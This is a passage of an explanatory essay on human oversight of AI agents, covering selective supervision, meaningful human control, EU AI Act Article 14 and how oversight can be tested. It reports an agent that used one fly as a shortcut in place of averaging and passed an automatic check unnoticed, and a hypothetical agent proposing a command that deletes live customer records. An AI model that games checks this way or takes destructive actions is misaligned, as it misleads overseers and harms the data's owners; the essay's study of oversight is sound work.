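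Passi and Singh base their argument partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on data about fruit flies. In one task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could quickly check a graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, he could tell without reading the agent's log that something had already gone wrong.

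The graph couldn't reveal every mistake. Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The graph would still look plausible, but each label would describe the wrong moment.

Another agent had to compare the flies' average speed with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A monitor that scored only final results would not have sent this run to a supervisor.

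These cases show how an expert can choose a useful cue and what that cue can miss, but not how many errors selective supervision catches overall. The ParallelPilot experiment measured a gain in productivity, not in errors caught. In Yan's experiment with approval prompts, removing most of the harmless requests didn't visibly help people refuse the bad ones. The best argument for selective supervision is that someone supervising ten agents can't check everything, and without a deliberate method they will check whatever catches their eye.

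A supervisor can look for errors that the alerts miss by fully reviewing a random sample of the runs that raised no alert. If 3 out of 50 contain a serious error, the best estimate is that 6 per cent of all such runs do, although the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 17 per cent. It could be higher still if the reviewer misses errors. These reviews would take time away from supervising other agents, but they would give the supervisor regular practice at examining an agent's work closely.

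## What law and ethics count as meaningful human control

A company with one person supervising ten agents can truthfully claim that a human oversees its AI, even if that person has time to read almost nothing. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define what more real control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and it still has no universally accepted definition.

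### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that meaningful control requires more than being in the loop. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information to base a decision on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process.

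Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is what the system would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

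The reasons don't have to be those of the person operating the system. A self-driving car should follow traffic law even if its passenger wants to interpret it more loosely. The reasons don't have to be good either. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. They don't need this understanding at the moment of the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of good judgement at the time of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

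### A command that nobody read

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear old files from a test server. The agent confuses the test server with the live one and proposes a command that would delete the company's customer records. The programmer has already approved fifty harmless commands that morning and clicks "yes" without reading this one.

Applied to this case, the tracking test requires the system, which includes the programmer as well as the agent, to run commands that would only clear old files but not commands that would destroy the records. A programmer who approves everything meets only the first requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system only has to be reliable enough for its purpose, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, would fall short of any sensible threshold.

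Whether the deletion is traceable depends on what the people involved understood. If the prompt plainly named the live server, and the programmer knew that the agent could delete data there and that the company would hold them responsible, the deletion traces back to the programmer's choice to click without reading. But suppose the prompt showed only a script's name. The agent's developers knew scripts could reach live data but assumed users would check. The programmer accepted responsibility for the agent's work but wrongly believed it couldn't reach the live server. Unless someone else in the company understood both the danger and their own responsibility, nobody satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with weapons, where programmers know a weapon's limits but commanders overestimate it.

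A working stop button satisfies neither condition by itself. It makes the system respond to the value of the records only if someone presses it to protect them, and the programmer doesn't know there is anything to stop. The button also doesn't give anyone the understanding that tracing requires.

A rule that blocked deletions on the live server would have done better, even with nobody watching. It would have stopped the command because the records were valuable, and its effects would trace back to a person who wrote it with the risk in mind. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that control does not always require a person to act close to the event. They suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane.

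### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the practical aim of reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | The programmer who clicked "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change what the system does or what results from it | Met, because "no" would have blocked the command |
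| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Not met, because the programmer hadn't read the command |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job | Doubtful after fifty routine prompts |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other aims suitable weight | Doubtful if the programmer mainly wanted to finish |

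On this account, a stop button provides only causal power, and it doesn't provide even that if it is broken or the person has just a split second to use it.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The programmer might then seem blameless, because they lacked the relevant knowledge when they clicked. Tracing handles this case better because it also considers their earlier decision not to read.

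The conditions help identify why oversight fails. A recruiter who has to fill vacancies with the strongest candidates and keep the selection fair may have conflicting intentions. Holding overseers to account can make them more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful result through to avoid writing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job needs to be well designed, since people who find the work motivating are more likely to want to do it well.

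### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI for hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components in certain regulated products. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can carry out a list of tasks.

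The duties below follow the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The example is an invented agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails the unsuccessful ones. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, classify recruitment agents of this kind as high-risk.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. For example, if the agent gives low scores to people who have taken a career break, the recruiter is unlikely to notice this from one application, so the display would need to show patterns across many candidates.

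**Awareness of automation bias.** The recruiter must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the agent's output. This is probably the weakest duty, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the list singles out this bias when exhaustion, motivation and other biases matter too.

The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might estimate future performance or only give a place in the ranking. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list doesn't mention the system's input. If the agent never received the second page of an application, the score can still mislead a recruiter who understands it perfectly.

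In any given case, the recruiter must be able to ignore, override or reverse the agent's output, or decide not to use the agent at all. An override button is of little use to a junior employee who lacks permission to use it, so Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

**Stopping.** The recruiter must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it halts "in a safe state". A safe state for the hiring agent might mean that it sends no more emails and keeps every application on file.

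When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

All the listed duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which lets a provider adapt them to the system but makes it hard to know in advance what is enough. Sterz and colleagues find that the duties broadly match causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but include little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions.

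### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but providers don't yet have to follow it. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

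The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but may narrow its reach. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements where other EU product laws give equivalent protection. Systems of a type and model already on the market before the rules apply also get a grace period until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system that was never built to meet Article 14.

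### What the article leaves open for agents

Many agents fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The oversight duties would probably not apply to the programmer's agent or the ticket buyer's agent, although each can do expensive damage.

For covered agents, the article sets no limit on how long a stop may take and doesn't require an agent to wait for approval before an irreversible action. Suppose the hiring agent sends 300 rejections a minute and the recruiter notices the error after two minutes. Even if the stop button works instantly, 600 people will already have been sent rejections, and the power to "reverse" a decision won't help the company hire a candidate who has since accepted another offer.

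The article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a fast agent must wait before it sends anything, or get a person's approval for each batch. But that would be an interpretation of a general principle, and a provider could argue for a weaker measure. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

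Technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. This reading is strict but sensible, since a recruiter can hardly understand a system's limits when its own provider no longer knows them.

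### The objection that oversight legitimises bad systems

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that the policies therefore do harm. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, so the promise of review makes it easier to adopt algorithms that the agency should have rejected.

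The objection is still relevant. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in the current wave of American rules for government AI. The objection applies less to Article 14 than to a rule that only requires a reviewer, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. If people can't oversee a system effectively, the provider hasn't complied. But this protects the public only if someone checks whether the oversight works.

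### The objection that the overseer takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The legal scholar Melanie Fink raises a similar concern about Article 14, comparing the overseer to a sponge that soaks up liability. Article 14 places its design duties on companies, but after a bad decision a company could still argue that the recruiter had an override button and should have used it.

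Both accounts of control give reasons not to put all the blame on the overseer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain orders Jim to choose a prisoner for execution and threatens to kill all the prisoners if he refuses. Jim makes the choice, but responsibility traces back to the captain, who forced it on him. By the same reasoning, a company that gives a recruiter four seconds per candidate bears much of the responsibility for what the recruiter misses. Sterz and colleagues similarly say that an overseer and a deployer can share responsibility when both could have prevented the harm.

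People's sense of responsibility seems to partly follow these conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A court or employer may still blame them.

### The case for keeping a person involved

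Even imperfect oversight catches some errors. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people identified mistakes by automated systems, and warn against dismissing oversight before establishing what would make it effective. They also describe a promising way to divide work between people and a classifier. The classifier produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent, of including the right one. The system uses the answer if there is only one in the set, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people and the classifier were more accurate together when people could choose only from this set.

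Oversight can also assign responsibility fairly. If an organisation names a person with real authority over a system, a rejected candidate has someone to ask for reasons, and the organisation can't credibly blame the computer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to help prevent harm as well as identify who is to blame afterwards, because people who know they are responsible have a reason to prevent it. This answers Elish and Fink only where the person has the time, knowledge and power to act. Otherwise, naming an overseer gives the organisation the kind of scapegoat Elish and Fink warn about.

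### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green would instead require the organisation to justify its plans before it uses an algorithm. A government agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review and approve this justification democratically. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, so critics would no longer have to wait for harm before they could show that oversight had failed.

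*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but the programmer who deleted the customer records could have met every item on the list. The auditor could instead watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

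In a hypothetical example, an employer plants 40 unfair rankings among 1,000 ordinary ones over several weeks, and holds back all the agent's emails so that no real candidate is harmed. If recruiters correct 10 of the 40, the estimated detection rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 14 to 40 per cent. The employer would also need to count how many sound rankings the recruiters changed. Planting 500 errors would make the estimate more precise but less realistic, because errors would be unusually common.

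Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive and need expertise that small companies often lack. The results may not apply to another workplace, or to the same one after the staff change or the system is updated. Fairness is particularly hard to test because definitions of it can conflict, so experts may disagree about which rankings the recruiters should have corrected. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by using a checklist first and running an experiment if the result isn't clear enough.

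Someone would still have to decide what detection rate is high enough. Article 14 gives no figure, and a single figure would make little sense for both a hiring agent and a medical device. But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always claim afterwards that its own was the best possible. A measured detection rate of 25 per cent would at least make that claim harder to defend.
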